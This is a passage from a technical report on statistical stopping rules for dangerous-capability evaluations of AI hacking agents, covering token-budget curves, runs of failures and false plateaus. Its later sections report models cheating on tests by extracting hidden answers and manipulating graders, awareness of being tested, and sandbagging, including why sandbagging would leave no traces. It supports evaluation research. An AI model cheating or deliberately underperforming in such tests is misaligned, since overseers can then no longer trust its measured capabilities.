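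Raising the limit by 1% raises the cost by 1% and adds 0.043 points to the score. The cost per success falls only while that gain is more than 1% of the current score, so it reaches its minimum at a score of 4.3%. A tester who stopped there would report 4.3% for a model that reaches 30% with more tokens and is still improving. Whenever the score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the limit, the minimum comes where the score equals 0.43 times the gain per tenfold increase in the limit, which is near the bottom of the curve.

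That point is still useful for estimating what an attacker with many targets would do, since a limit of 270,000 tokens per attempt breaks into the most servers for a given total number of tokens. Irregular recommends the measure for this kind of attacker and warns that it is much less suitable for skilled groups with a single sensitive target. Averaging over tasks also hides the hard ones. If a server can be broken into only after 10 million tokens, attempts with a lower limit never succeed, so there is no figure for tokens per success at those limits. A tester should therefore calculate the minimum separately for hard tasks. AISI partly did this by publishing curves for subsets of difficult challenges.

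Irregular also ties the decision to stop to the attacker's resources. When a model never solves a task, Irregular wants testers to report how much they spent before giving up, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 in tokens is very different from one abandoned after $2. It recommends a buffer for attackers with better agents. It also recommends reporting token counts alongside dollar figures, because a success that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year.

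### Stopping when the threshold is out of reach

The margin rule is the reference's own synthesis and does not come from any source. It combines the slope of the curve, the distance to the threshold and the attacker's budget:

tenfold increases needed = (threshold − score) / gain per tenfold increase

If the score is 20, the threshold is 50 and each tenfold increase in budget adds 10 points, reaching the threshold takes three tenfold increases, or a thousand times the budget. The tester stops if that budget is more than the relevant attacker could spend. Unlike the slope threshold, this rule can end testing while the score is still rising.

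An attacker may be able to afford a thousandfold increase in tokens. AISI paid about $10 per attempt with a 50-million-token limit. At that rate, an attempt with 10 million tokens costs about $2, and one with a thousand times as many costs about $2,000. Many criminal groups could pay that to break into a bank, so the tester should state the margin in money or tokens, not as a multiple.

The estimate also depends on the curve staying straight. If the curve is logistic (S-shaped), its slope will increase from 10 points at a score of 20 to almost 16 at a score of 50, and the model will cross the threshold after a 165-fold increase in the token budget, for about $330. The slope itself is also uncertain. With 1,000 independent attempts, a slope of 10 is based on about 30 successes in the second half of the token budget, so sampling error alone means the true slope could be anywhere from about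 6.4 to 13.5. Even if the line is straight, the increase needed could be from about 170-fold to 50,000-fold. A cautious tester would use the steepest slope consistent with the data.

A new scaffold is a bigger problem, because it raises the score at every budget. If a debugger adds 20 points, the score becomes 40, and a single tenfold increase in tokens is enough to reach the threshold. The tester could subtract an allowance for scaffolds nobody has tried yet, but a realistic allowance may use up the whole margin. On SWE-Bench Verified, the best public scaffold scored 29 points higher than a simple one with the same model. Subtracting 29 points from a margin of 30 leaves 1 point, which the model would gain with 26% more tokens. The margin rule is therefore only persuasive when the score is very far from the threshold, or when the tester has already searched hard for better scaffolds.

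### The error of looking until the curve is flat

All of these rules involve checking results while the test is running, and repeated checks introduce a bias. A single significance test at the 5% level will wrongly report a difference between two equally good models 5% of the time. If the tester checks five times as the data accumulate and stops at the first significant result, the error rate rises to about 14%, or about 19% with ten checks. *Optional stopping in data collection* (2013) notes that with a check after every new data point, the test will eventually reject a true hypothesis.

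The same thing happens to a tester who keeps extending a budget until the curve looks flat. Suppose a model gains 2 points per tenfold increase in tokens, twice the one-point limit. With 355 attempts, it looks flat by chance about 37% of the time after any one doubling of the budget. If the tester checks after each of four doublings and stops at the first flat result, the chance of a false plateau is 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%. The reported slope will also be too low, because the test ended just after the model had unusually few successes.

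*Optional stopping in data collection* recommends stopping once the interval is narrow enough, rather than once the result is significant. An interval's width depends mostly on the number of attempts, so this rule favours lucky results much less. Near zero, however, the width also depends on the result. An early run of failures gives a low estimate and a narrow interval, so the test ends before any success has had a chance to appear. Optstop has a safeguard for success rates below 1% for this reason.

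### Three remedies

The easiest remedy is to fix the rule before testing starts, including the token cap, the number of attempts, the slope limit and the number of checks. In the example above, a single planned check would have reduced the chance of a false plateau from 84% to 37%. Requiring two flat doublings in a row, with four checks, would reduce it to about 31%. Both rates are still too high, and only more attempts will lower them much further.

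Another remedy is to make each check stricter, so that the overall error rate stays at the intended level. Arviv and colleagues use a method that Stuart Pocock devised for clinical trials, which applies the same stricter limit at every check. With five checks, each has to meet a significance level of about 1.6% to keep the overall error at 5%. *Group Sequential Design with Posterior and Posterior Predictive Probabilities* (2025) describes a Bayesian version, which sets its thresholds by simulating the whole procedure and estimating its error rates.

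The same correction works when testing for flatness. To rule out a gain of 2 points per tenfold increase with 95% confidence in a single check, the tester needs about 500 attempts with no successes in the second half of the budget. With four checks, the tester needs about 725 such attempts at each check. Pocock's method requires the tester to set the number of checks in advance, which is awkward if the budget might grow.

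Anytime-valid intervals remove that restriction. An ordinary interval carries its guarantee only at a number of queries chosen beforehand, as *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each attempt, that all contain the true value at the same time with a stated probability. The tester can look after every attempt and stop for any reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which concerns research into the internal workings of models, gives a simple formula. After *n* attempts, the margin on either side of the measured score is

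*b*ₙ = √[ln(2/δₙ) / (2*n*)], with δₙ = 6δ / (π²*n*²)

Here δ is the total error the tester will accept, and the formula allots a smaller part of it, δₙ, to each successive attempt. With δ at 5% and 1,000 attempts, the margin is 9.5 points, whereas the ordinary formula gives 2.5 for a score of 20. The wider margin is a serious drawback when the tester needs a precise score, but a minor one when the score is far from the threshold. If the measured score is 20, the upper end of the interval drops below a threshold of 50 after about 70 attempts, and the tester can stop there even after checking the result 70 times.

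Sharper methods test a hypothesis by betting against it. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets attempt by attempt. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), an audit of how models read financial charts, uses this approach because testers often stop when the testing budget runs out or "the run looked done". The bets have to be on independent results, so a tester should combine ten attempts at the same server into one bet. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same idea to build anytime-valid intervals, which narrow faster when the results vary less.

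Optstop applies no such correction. Pilditch relies on the Bayesian principle that conclusions depend only on the data and the prior assumptions, not on why the tester stopped. Critics reply that the stated odds stay accurate only if the prior resembles the process that generated the data. *Optional stopping problems*, a forum summary of a paper by de Heide and Grünwald, describes simulations in which the odds became inaccurate when the prior and that process differed. Optstop's default prior is centred on a success rate of 50%, which is a poor match for a rare and dangerous skill, although a large amount of data would outweigh it. Early stopping did not cause the 80% coverage in Pilditch's simulations, because those runs used fixed sample sizes.

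Even an anytime-valid interval covers only the set-up that the tester ran.

### What each rule decides

| Rule | Testing stops when | Question it answers | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval width or minimum detectable effect | The interval is narrow enough | How accurately is the score known under this set-up? | Precision |
| Stabilisation or diminishing returns | The interval has almost stopped narrowing | Would more attempts make the score much more precise? | Precision |
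| Threshold crossing | The whole interval is on one side of the danger mark | Is the score under this set-up above or below the mark? | Precision |
| Value of information | Another query is not worth its price | Which of the listed set-ups is best? | Neither, as it covers only set-ups already on the list |
| Slope threshold | The gain per tenfold increase is below a limit | Does more of the same effort still raise the score? | Ceiling, for one kind of effort |
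| Minimum cost per success | A higher limit would make each success dearer | What budget would a cost-conscious attacker choose? | Neither |
| Margin rule (the reference's own) | The budget needed to cross the threshold is beyond the attacker's means | Could more of the same effort change the finding? | Ceiling, for one kind of effort |

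## What does a run of failures prove?

Any of these rules can end a test in which the model never succeeded. Suppose a model fails all 60 of its attempts to break into practice server 38. Its measured success rate is zero, but a model that succeeds on one attempt in a hundred would still have a 55% chance of failing all 60.

### The rule of three

As with pass@*k*, all *n* independent attempts fail with chance (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule for samples larger than 30, as a reminder to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths.

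After 60 failures the bound is 5% (4.9% without the rounding), and after 1,000 it is 0.3%. It never reaches zero.

A bound of 5% gives little assurance against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, someone who makes 60 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that such an attacker has no more than a 5% chance, the tester would need about 3,500 consecutive failures, or 58 for every attempt the attacker can make.

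The bound is not an estimate of the success rate either. A Bayesian estimate combines the data with a prior, which describes how likely each rate seemed before testing. If every rate seemed equally likely, the average rate after 60 failures is 1.6%. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice intended to be neutral, gives 0.8%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* treats such conflicts as a reason to put all the available information into the prior. It also warns that using the 95% bound out of caution can backfire in later calculations. For example, ten failures give a bound of 26%, so ranking models by their bounds would mostly rank them by how little testing they had received.

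### Sixty attempts at twelve tasks

Now suppose the 60 failures are five attempts at each of twelve tasks. The 5% bound on the average success rate still holds for those twelve tasks, even if some are harder than others. But testers usually want to know about all tasks of that kind, and they have sampled only twelve. A model that can solve a task tends to solve it repeatedly, so a fifth failure on the same task reveals little about a thirteenth task.

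*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly repeated attempts at the same problem agree. The study ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times per problem under each of two prompts. On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The median intraclass correlation was 0.744, where 0 means runs on the same problem are no more alike than runs on different problems and 1 means they always agree.

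The standard correction divides the number of attempts by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation. With five attempts per task and a correlation of 0.744, the design effect is 3.98, so 60 attempts are equivalent to about 15 independent ones, and the bound rises from 5% to about 18%. The correction is only approximate when every attempt fails. Giving each task its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution that gives the same correlation, produces a bound of about 15%.

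The correlation depends on the model and the tasks, and ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 in the data of Zhou and colleagues, who kept the randomness of the models' answers fairly low. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on 35. Differences between runs of the same task accounted for 34% of the variance, which implies a correlation of about 0.66 and would make the 60 attempts equivalent to about 16 independent ones. Hacking agents may be less consistent, since both models in the government testers' joint exercise had mixed results on about half of the Intercode tasks.

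A tester who only wants to bound the success rate on a kind of task should attempt 60 different tasks once each. Even these attempts are not independent if they share an obstacle. If all 60 fail because the scaffold has no network access, for example, the failures amount to a single observation about the scaffold.

### Would the procedure have succeeded?

The rule of three bounds the success rate under one set-up. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint, asks how far a run of failures should shift belief between two hypotheses about the model. Under H₁ the model has the dangerous capability, and under H₀ it does not. (Kaur's own terms are elevated and acceptable risk.) Let *q*₁ be the chance that one trial of the test procedure succeeds if H₁ is true, and *q*₀ the chance if H₀ is true. After *n* independent failures, the odds of H₁ against H₀ are multiplied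 by

Λ₀ = [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

Kaur measures the evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds:

evidence = *n* × |log₂[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]|

If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time when the capability is present and 10% of the time when it is absent, one failure cuts the odds that the capability is present by a factor of nine, or 3.17 bits of evidence. If the success rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the tester needs about 4,400 failures in a row for the same evidence.

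To multiply the odds by a factor τ or less, the tester needs

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]

In Kaur's example, *q*₁ is 1%, *q*₀ is 0.5%, and τ is 0.1 (a tenfold shift), so the formula gives 458 trials. This compares a risky model with one half as risky. If instead a model without the capability can never succeed, *q*₀ is zero and 230 trials are enough.

| *q*₁, chance of success if the capability is present | *q*₀, chance if it is absent | Failures needed for a tenfold shift |
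|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 458 |
| 1% | 0% | 230 |
| 10% | 0% | 22 |
| 50% | 0% | 4 |
| 90% | 10% | 2 |
| 90% | 85% | 6 |
| 90% | 90% | No number is enough |

Improving the procedure to raise *q*₁ from 1% to 10% is worth as much as running ten times as many trials. A high success rate is not enough by itself, because failures provide no evidence if the procedure succeeds equally often whether or not the model has the capability. This could happen if the answers to a multiple-choice test are easy to guess, or if fine-tuning teaches the model the skill.

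The required shift depends on the stakes. Kaur sets τ at 1/(*L* × *O*₀), where *L* is how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay unnecessarily, and *O*₀ is the odds before testing. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers a wrongful release a hundred times worse needs a hundredfold shift. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, that takes 915 failures.

A result's evidential ceiling, in Kaur's terms, is the most it can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. If *q*₀ is half of *q*₁ and *q*₁ is below about 1.4 in 100,000, then 100,000 independent trials that all fail cannot halve the odds. AISI paid about $10 for a long hacking attempt, and at that price the trials would cost about $1 million. In such cases, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

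Kaur's formulas are correct, and recalculating the examples gives the same figures, but two of the accompanying claims need qualification. Kaur writes that when the question is whether a model can produce an output at all, a run of failures is almost no evidence "whatever *n* is". That holds only while *n* × *q*₁ is small. If *q*₁ is 0.1% and *q*₀ is zero, 3,000 failures cut the odds that the model can produce the output by a factor of 20.

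Kaur also argues that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful output. In that example, a risky model would produce about five harmful outputs and an acceptable one between two and three. One harmful output is fewer than either would produce, so both results favour the acceptable model, as Kaur acknowledges. The comparison has no bearing on whether a model can break into a server, because one genuine success shows that it can.

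Testers can also misapply the formula by counting the wrong thing as a trial. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial. Kaur counts another trial only if the tester restarts the whole procedure with a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over.

### Measuring the procedure with a positive control

A tester can estimate *q*₁ by running the procedure on a positive control. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them, and without that rate nobody can judge how much a run of failures proves.

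Few laboratories could afford many control runs, and the rule of three applies to those runs too. If the procedure succeeds in all ten control runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that *q*₁ is at least 74%. If *q*₀ is zero, one failure on the target model then cuts the odds by a factor of at least 3.9. With only three control runs, all successful, that factor falls to at least 1.6.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built controls with the password method that *The Elicitation Game* also used. Without the password, their models imitated a weaker model. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the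 skill, however many the researchers used.

A control's result therefore depends on both the procedure and the materials available for it. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who write the demonstrations. If a model is better at hacking than its testers, a success rate measured on an older, weaker control would overstate how well the procedure works on it.

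Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that prompting did not reliably recover hidden skills, while training on one correct demonstration restored full performance in every model that had them. They caution that skills may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that underperform for other reasons. The same training also sometimes raised the scores of models that were hiding nothing, so *q*₀ is above zero if the question is whether a model is holding back.

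The AI Security Institute says current elicitation methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. Success on the control may therefore be weak evidence that a procedure would work on the target. Suppose the procedure succeeds on the control 90% of the time but would succeed on the target only 30% of the time, even if the target had the skill. With *q*₀ at zero, three failures appear to cut the odds that the target has the skill by a factor of 1,000, but they actually cut them by a factor of 2.9. Kaur makes the same point about a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, because *q*₁ measured on the control then overstates what the procedure can reveal about the target.

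The formula also omits the chance that the procedure cannot work on the target at all. If that chance is 10%, the probability that every run fails is at least 10% even when the capability is present, so repeating the procedure can cut the odds that the capability is present by no more than tenfold. Three failures at a *q*₁ of 90% already come close to that limit. To go beyond it, the tester needs a procedure with different weaknesses, such as fine-tuning in addition to a new scaffold, or a team that works separately.

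### Arguments that a model lacks a capability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reports that developers were relying mainly on inability arguments, meaning arguments that a model cannot cause catastrophic harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists the premises of such an argument. One is that the model fails tasks that stand in for the harmful activity, even after fine-tuning. Another is that fine-tuning reliably elicits the ability to do those tasks, which in Kaur's notation means that *q*₁ is close to 1. The remaining premises concern whether the tasks represent the danger, whether the testers are as resourceful as the attackers, and whether the model will stay incapable while in use.

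*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of argument on a published example. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth and awareness of its own situation it would need to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if each claim was true than if it was false, the comparison behind Kaur's formula. They decided against reporting numbers because the likelihoods were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use.

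The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities relevant to deployment. Their objection to precise numbers is reasonable, and Kaur concedes that *q*₀ is hard to estimate. A rough calculation would still be useful, because doubts about whether test results carry over to deployment limit how strong the evidence can get, however many tests the model fails.

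Bukkapatnam and Karuturi avoid *q*₁ and *q*₀ by using a one-sided hypothesis test for the absence of a capability. The test uses a threshold success rate and the number of successes in *n* independent trials. When there are no successes, it leads back to the rule of three, which also assumes that the trials are independent.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probability that each test query will elicit the unwanted behavior. The method fits an extreme-value distribution, which models the largest values in a sample, and extrapolates to the much larger number of queries a model will receive after release. This distinguishes an unlikely behavior from an almost impossible one, even if neither appears in testing. The forecast depends on future queries resembling the test queries, and the method would be hard to apply to a long hacking attempt, which can succeed in many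 different ways.

### A plateau is a run of failures to improve

The same comparison applies when a tester keeps trying new scaffolds and the score stays flat, but the hypothesis needs to be more specific than "a better scaffold exists". Shah and colleagues think there is always some way to raise a score, and no run of failures can count against something that is always true. A testable hypothesis would be that an attacker with a month to prepare could find a change worth at least 20 points.

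Before adding the debugger, the tester spent 40 hours trying four changes on the practice servers, and none improved the score. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the 20-point change existed, and that each idea had a 10% chance of finding it if it did. Four failures would lower the probability that it exists from 50% to 40%. If all four ideas were minor changes to the instructions, with a 1% chance each, the probability would fall only to 49%.

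The tester would have learned nothing about the debugger by adding tokens instead, because longer attempts cannot supply a missing tool and so have a *q*₁ of zero. A long flat stretch may still be good evidence that more tokens would not help under the current scaffold.

A positive control could measure how often a search finds an improvement known to exist. In this design, which is original to this report, the tester would choose an older model for which a debugger is known to add 30 points, give ten separate teams a scaffold without one, and count how many teams add it within 40 hours. If eight do, *q*₁ is about 80%, and one 40-hour search without gains on a new model cuts the odds that a similar improvement remains unfound about fivefold. Because ten teams are a small sample, the tester could be 95% confident only of a twofold cut. Automated scaffold builders, like those Qian and colleagues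 used, would make more repetitions practical. Because the control can use only improvements that someone has already found, it will probably overstate the chance of finding one that nobody has thought of.

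## Why might a curve flatten while the capability is still there?

A long flat stretch is good evidence that a model lacks a skill only if the missing skill is the most likely explanation. A curve can also flatten because the test cuts attempts short, runs on broken machines, discards successes or has become too easy. A few models may score below their ability on purpose. More of the same effort reveals few of these problems, so the tester has to check for them separately.

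### Limits in the set-up

A token curve can rise only while attempts are still running. McFadyen and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, list turn caps, timeouts and poor context management among the limits that can produce an apparent plateau (a turn is one round in which the model acts and reads the result). They convert the usual cap of 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro to up to about 16 million tokens per attempt. If a tester kept that cap and raised the token budget to 30 million, the curve would be flat from 16 million onwards for any model, and *g* would be close to zero.

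A time limit works the same way but is less predictable. The usual limit on TerminalBench is 3.3 hours, which McFadyen and colleagues equate with up to 7.3 million tokens. The number of tokens a model can use in that time depends partly on how fast the developer's servers reply, so a busy server could lower the plateau. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for each model reply and reran every attempt that hit the 90-minute limit.

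Poor context management is harder to spot because the attempt keeps running. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. The smallest window in McFadyen and colleagues' study was 200,000 tokens, and a long hacking attempt exceeds that. Unless the scaffold saves what the model has learned, the model may spend its later tokens rediscovering it. To guard against this, their scaffold triggered a summary whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. AISI used a similar tool in its 50-million-token tests.

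To check for these limits, the tester can record why each attempt ended, then rerun a sample of the attempts that hit a limit with that limit lifted. The rerun is necessary because an attempt can hit a limit that didn't cause its failure. In the joint exercise, Model E hit its token limit on most of its Cybench failures but gained almost nothing from a higher one.

A test with several stages can also hide a skill behind an unrelated obstacle. AISI's Cooling Tower simulates an attack on the computers that control industrial machinery. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so AISI warned that its failure to complete the test did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI reported that a later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, but the model had changed, so this does not settle whether the early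 version had the industrial skill. Starting some of the early version's attempts beyond the office network would have tested that skill directly.

### Faults in the environment

The joint exercise has the best-documented faults. Seah and colleagues searched the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout", which suggest trouble with the test machine. They found such signs in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's.

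Some failures came from faults in the tasks that extra tokens would not have fixed. On Task 7, both agents failed all ten attempts. In one transcript, an agent could not download a file because the test machine could not look up the web address, although the testers could open the same file in an ordinary browser. On Task 79, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real one was "encrypt.py", and this mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

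A rough bound, which Seah and colleagues do not calculate, shows how much this could matter. Model F succeeded in about 56.5% of its Intercode attempts and Model E in about 67.5%. If every failure with signs of a fault had been a success, Model F would have gained about 17 points and Model E about 4, which would have erased Model E's lead. (The scores and the transcripts come from runs with different randomness settings, so the sums are approximate.)

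The true effect is probably much smaller. Seah and colleagues say the agents could still have solved the affected tasks in other ways, and that more capable models probably would have. The agents may also have caused some of the errors themselves, since in a third of its attempts Model F tried to use a tool that did not exist.

Seah and colleagues recommend checking that every task can be solved. The most direct way is for a person, or a script that contains the solution, to complete each task on the machine the model will use. If the script has to work around a fault, the tester fixes the fault before testing any model. An impossible task lowers the highest score a model can reach, and it can also make scores misleading if the model cheats. AISI once ran a hacking task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake, and the model tried so hard to cheat that it set off a security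 alert.

Another model's success can also help show that a test works. In late 2026, AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two Astra models' successes make it unlikely that a broken machine explains Sol's failures.

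Faults can also make a test too easy. A mistake in Zero Energy's router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. A successful run is still informative, but it demonstrates a somewhat shorter attack than the one AISI designed.

### Loops and early exits

The two agents in the joint exercise also failed in different ways. Seah and colleagues counted an agent as stuck if it made the same tool call on three or more turns in a row, which happened in 28.9% of Model E's attempts and 12.4% of Model F's. The wording of consecutive reasoning steps overlapped by more than 75% in 55.3% of Model E's attempts and 3.6% of Model F's. In one run, Model E said on consecutive turns that it was giving up but did not stop.

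Model F abandoned about 40% of its failed runs, while Model E abandoned fewer than 10%. A token curve looks flat in both cases, because Model E spends the extra tokens repeating itself and Model F quits before using them.

The exercise gives only weak evidence that both agents could have solved more tasks with better habits. Asking for more explicit reasoning lowered Model F's abandonment rate to between 30% and 33%, but its success rate did not rise. Increasing the randomness of Model E's output more than doubled the number of distinct actions it tried on Intercode, but its average score fell by 39%. Loops were also much more common on hard tasks. An agent that lacks the skill for a task will often run out of new things to try, so looping may be a result of inability rather than its cause.

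Neither change was a clean test, because more randomness also makes an agent's individual steps less reliable. A better test would continue some of the attempts that ended in a loop or with the agent giving up, some from a fresh start, some with the give-up tool removed, and some with a small hint from a human. If a fresh start is enough for the agent to succeed, it already had the skill, and if it needs the hint, the hint shows what it lacked. Kapoor and colleagues point out that such hands-on help is impractical across hundreds of tasks but feasible in a small sample.

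### Tests that have become too easy

A curve also flattens when a model has solved everything in the test. Claude Mythos Preview completed the six longest of AISI's hacking tasks on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, so more tokens could not have raised its score on them. GPT-5.5 came close to doing the same. AISI's time horizon estimates for both models have very wide upper error bars because its tasks are too short to show where the models start to fail.

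Scores on the rest of the suite could still rise. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, on the tasks AISI rates as expert-level, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%. How long a task takes a human evidently isn't the same as how hard it is for a model. Averaging the two groups of tasks together would mix a curve that can't rise with one that might, so testers should plot them separately.

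A curve can flatten because the model has completed every task that can be solved. This is usually clear from a score near 100%, but it can also happen at lower scores. If eight of the 100 practice servers are broken, a model that gets into the other 92 has finished the test, although a score of 92 seems to leave room for improvement. The tester can only know this after checking whether each server can be solved.

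Otherwise the remedy is a harder test, but models may soon solve that too. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. The test distinguished the Astra models from Sol, but AISI called the result a floor for what the Astra models can do, not a ceiling.

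Cost can still distinguish models after their success rates have reached the maximum. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429 per solve, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

A harder suite can reveal differences in capability that an easier one no longer shows. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short, well-defined challenges at least once, which leaves little room to measure improvement. Irregular also tested it on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware.

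| FrontierCyber tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard tier than on the medium one, so the difficulty labels are an imperfect guide to how hard the tasks are for models. Both scored zero on the Elite challenges, the opposite of saturating a test. Those challenges might be beyond both models, or the set-up might have been inadequate, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

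### How the tester counts cheating

A model's score sometimes depends on a scoring decision. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules.

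| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The third is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol's software skills were not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

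The usual rule of counting cheating attempts as failures can create a false plateau between generations of models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that Sol's 11.3-hour result puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Part of this apparent stall in progress could come from the attempts that METR had to mark as failures.

The same thing can happen as the budget grows. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts on the practice servers, a model breaks in honestly 200 times, cheats 120 times and fails 680 times. The strict score, which counts cheating as failure, is 20%, and the lenient score, which counts it as success, is 32%. If doubling the token budget turns 60 of the failures into cheating, the strict score stays at 20% while the lenient score rises to 38%. The tester doesn't know how many of the 180 cheating attempts would have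 succeeded honestly, so the honest score could be anywhere from 20% to 38%. If the danger mark lies in that range, the test is inconclusive.

Other models also tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives AISI's figures for five models on hacking tasks. The share of runs in which a model tried to cheat ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with Sol at 12.6%. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. It treats the rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

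Testers can find much of the cheating by having a language model read the transcripts. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, built such a tool and found leaked solutions and manipulated graders in its own tests. Asking the tested model whether it cheated is less useful, since AISI found that models did not reliably admit it. Once testers know which attempts are affected, they can close the loophole, rerun those tasks and publish the score under both the strict and the lenient rule. METR believes that the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might recover some of the lost data.

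### Refusals and awareness of being tested

A model that refuses a task scores zero on it no matter how many tokens it can use. Refusals are usually easy to see in the transcript, and if the developer cooperates, testers can avoid them by using a version with its safeguards switched off. AISI did this on Zero Energy. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and one that METR calls "railfree", which presumably refuses less.

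Awareness of being tested is harder to handle, because it does not produce a score of zero that would prompt an investigation. METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and the scores alone do not show whether this raised or lowered them. METR worries more about future models with fewer visible faults, which might have learned to avoid detection. It says a traditional pre-release test cannot rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

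### Deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it has a skill but deliberately scores lower in tests. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that earlier researchers observed models doing this in some settings without being explicitly told to, and gives this as a reason to doubt that evaluations always reveal what a model can do.

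A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, would produce an unusually convincing plateau. Turn caps, broken files and loops leave traces, such as error messages or attempts that all end at the same point, but sandbagging may leave none. Because the limit on the score doesn't depend on tokens, attempts or tools, the curves for all three can level off at about the same height, which would ordinarily be a reason for confidence in the plateau. If the model also fails the same tasks every time, no task will have exactly one success, and the Good–Turing estimate of further gains will be zero. Two separate teams would find the same successes, and their large overlap would suggest that few remained to be found.

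Experiments on uncovering hidden skills have had some success. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes ten detection methods that one of its teams tried on models another team had built. Reading transcripts did not work, and tools for reading a model's internal activity were more promising but raised false alarms. The method that reliably recovered the hidden skills was training on a single correct example, which Taylor and colleagues reported from the same project.

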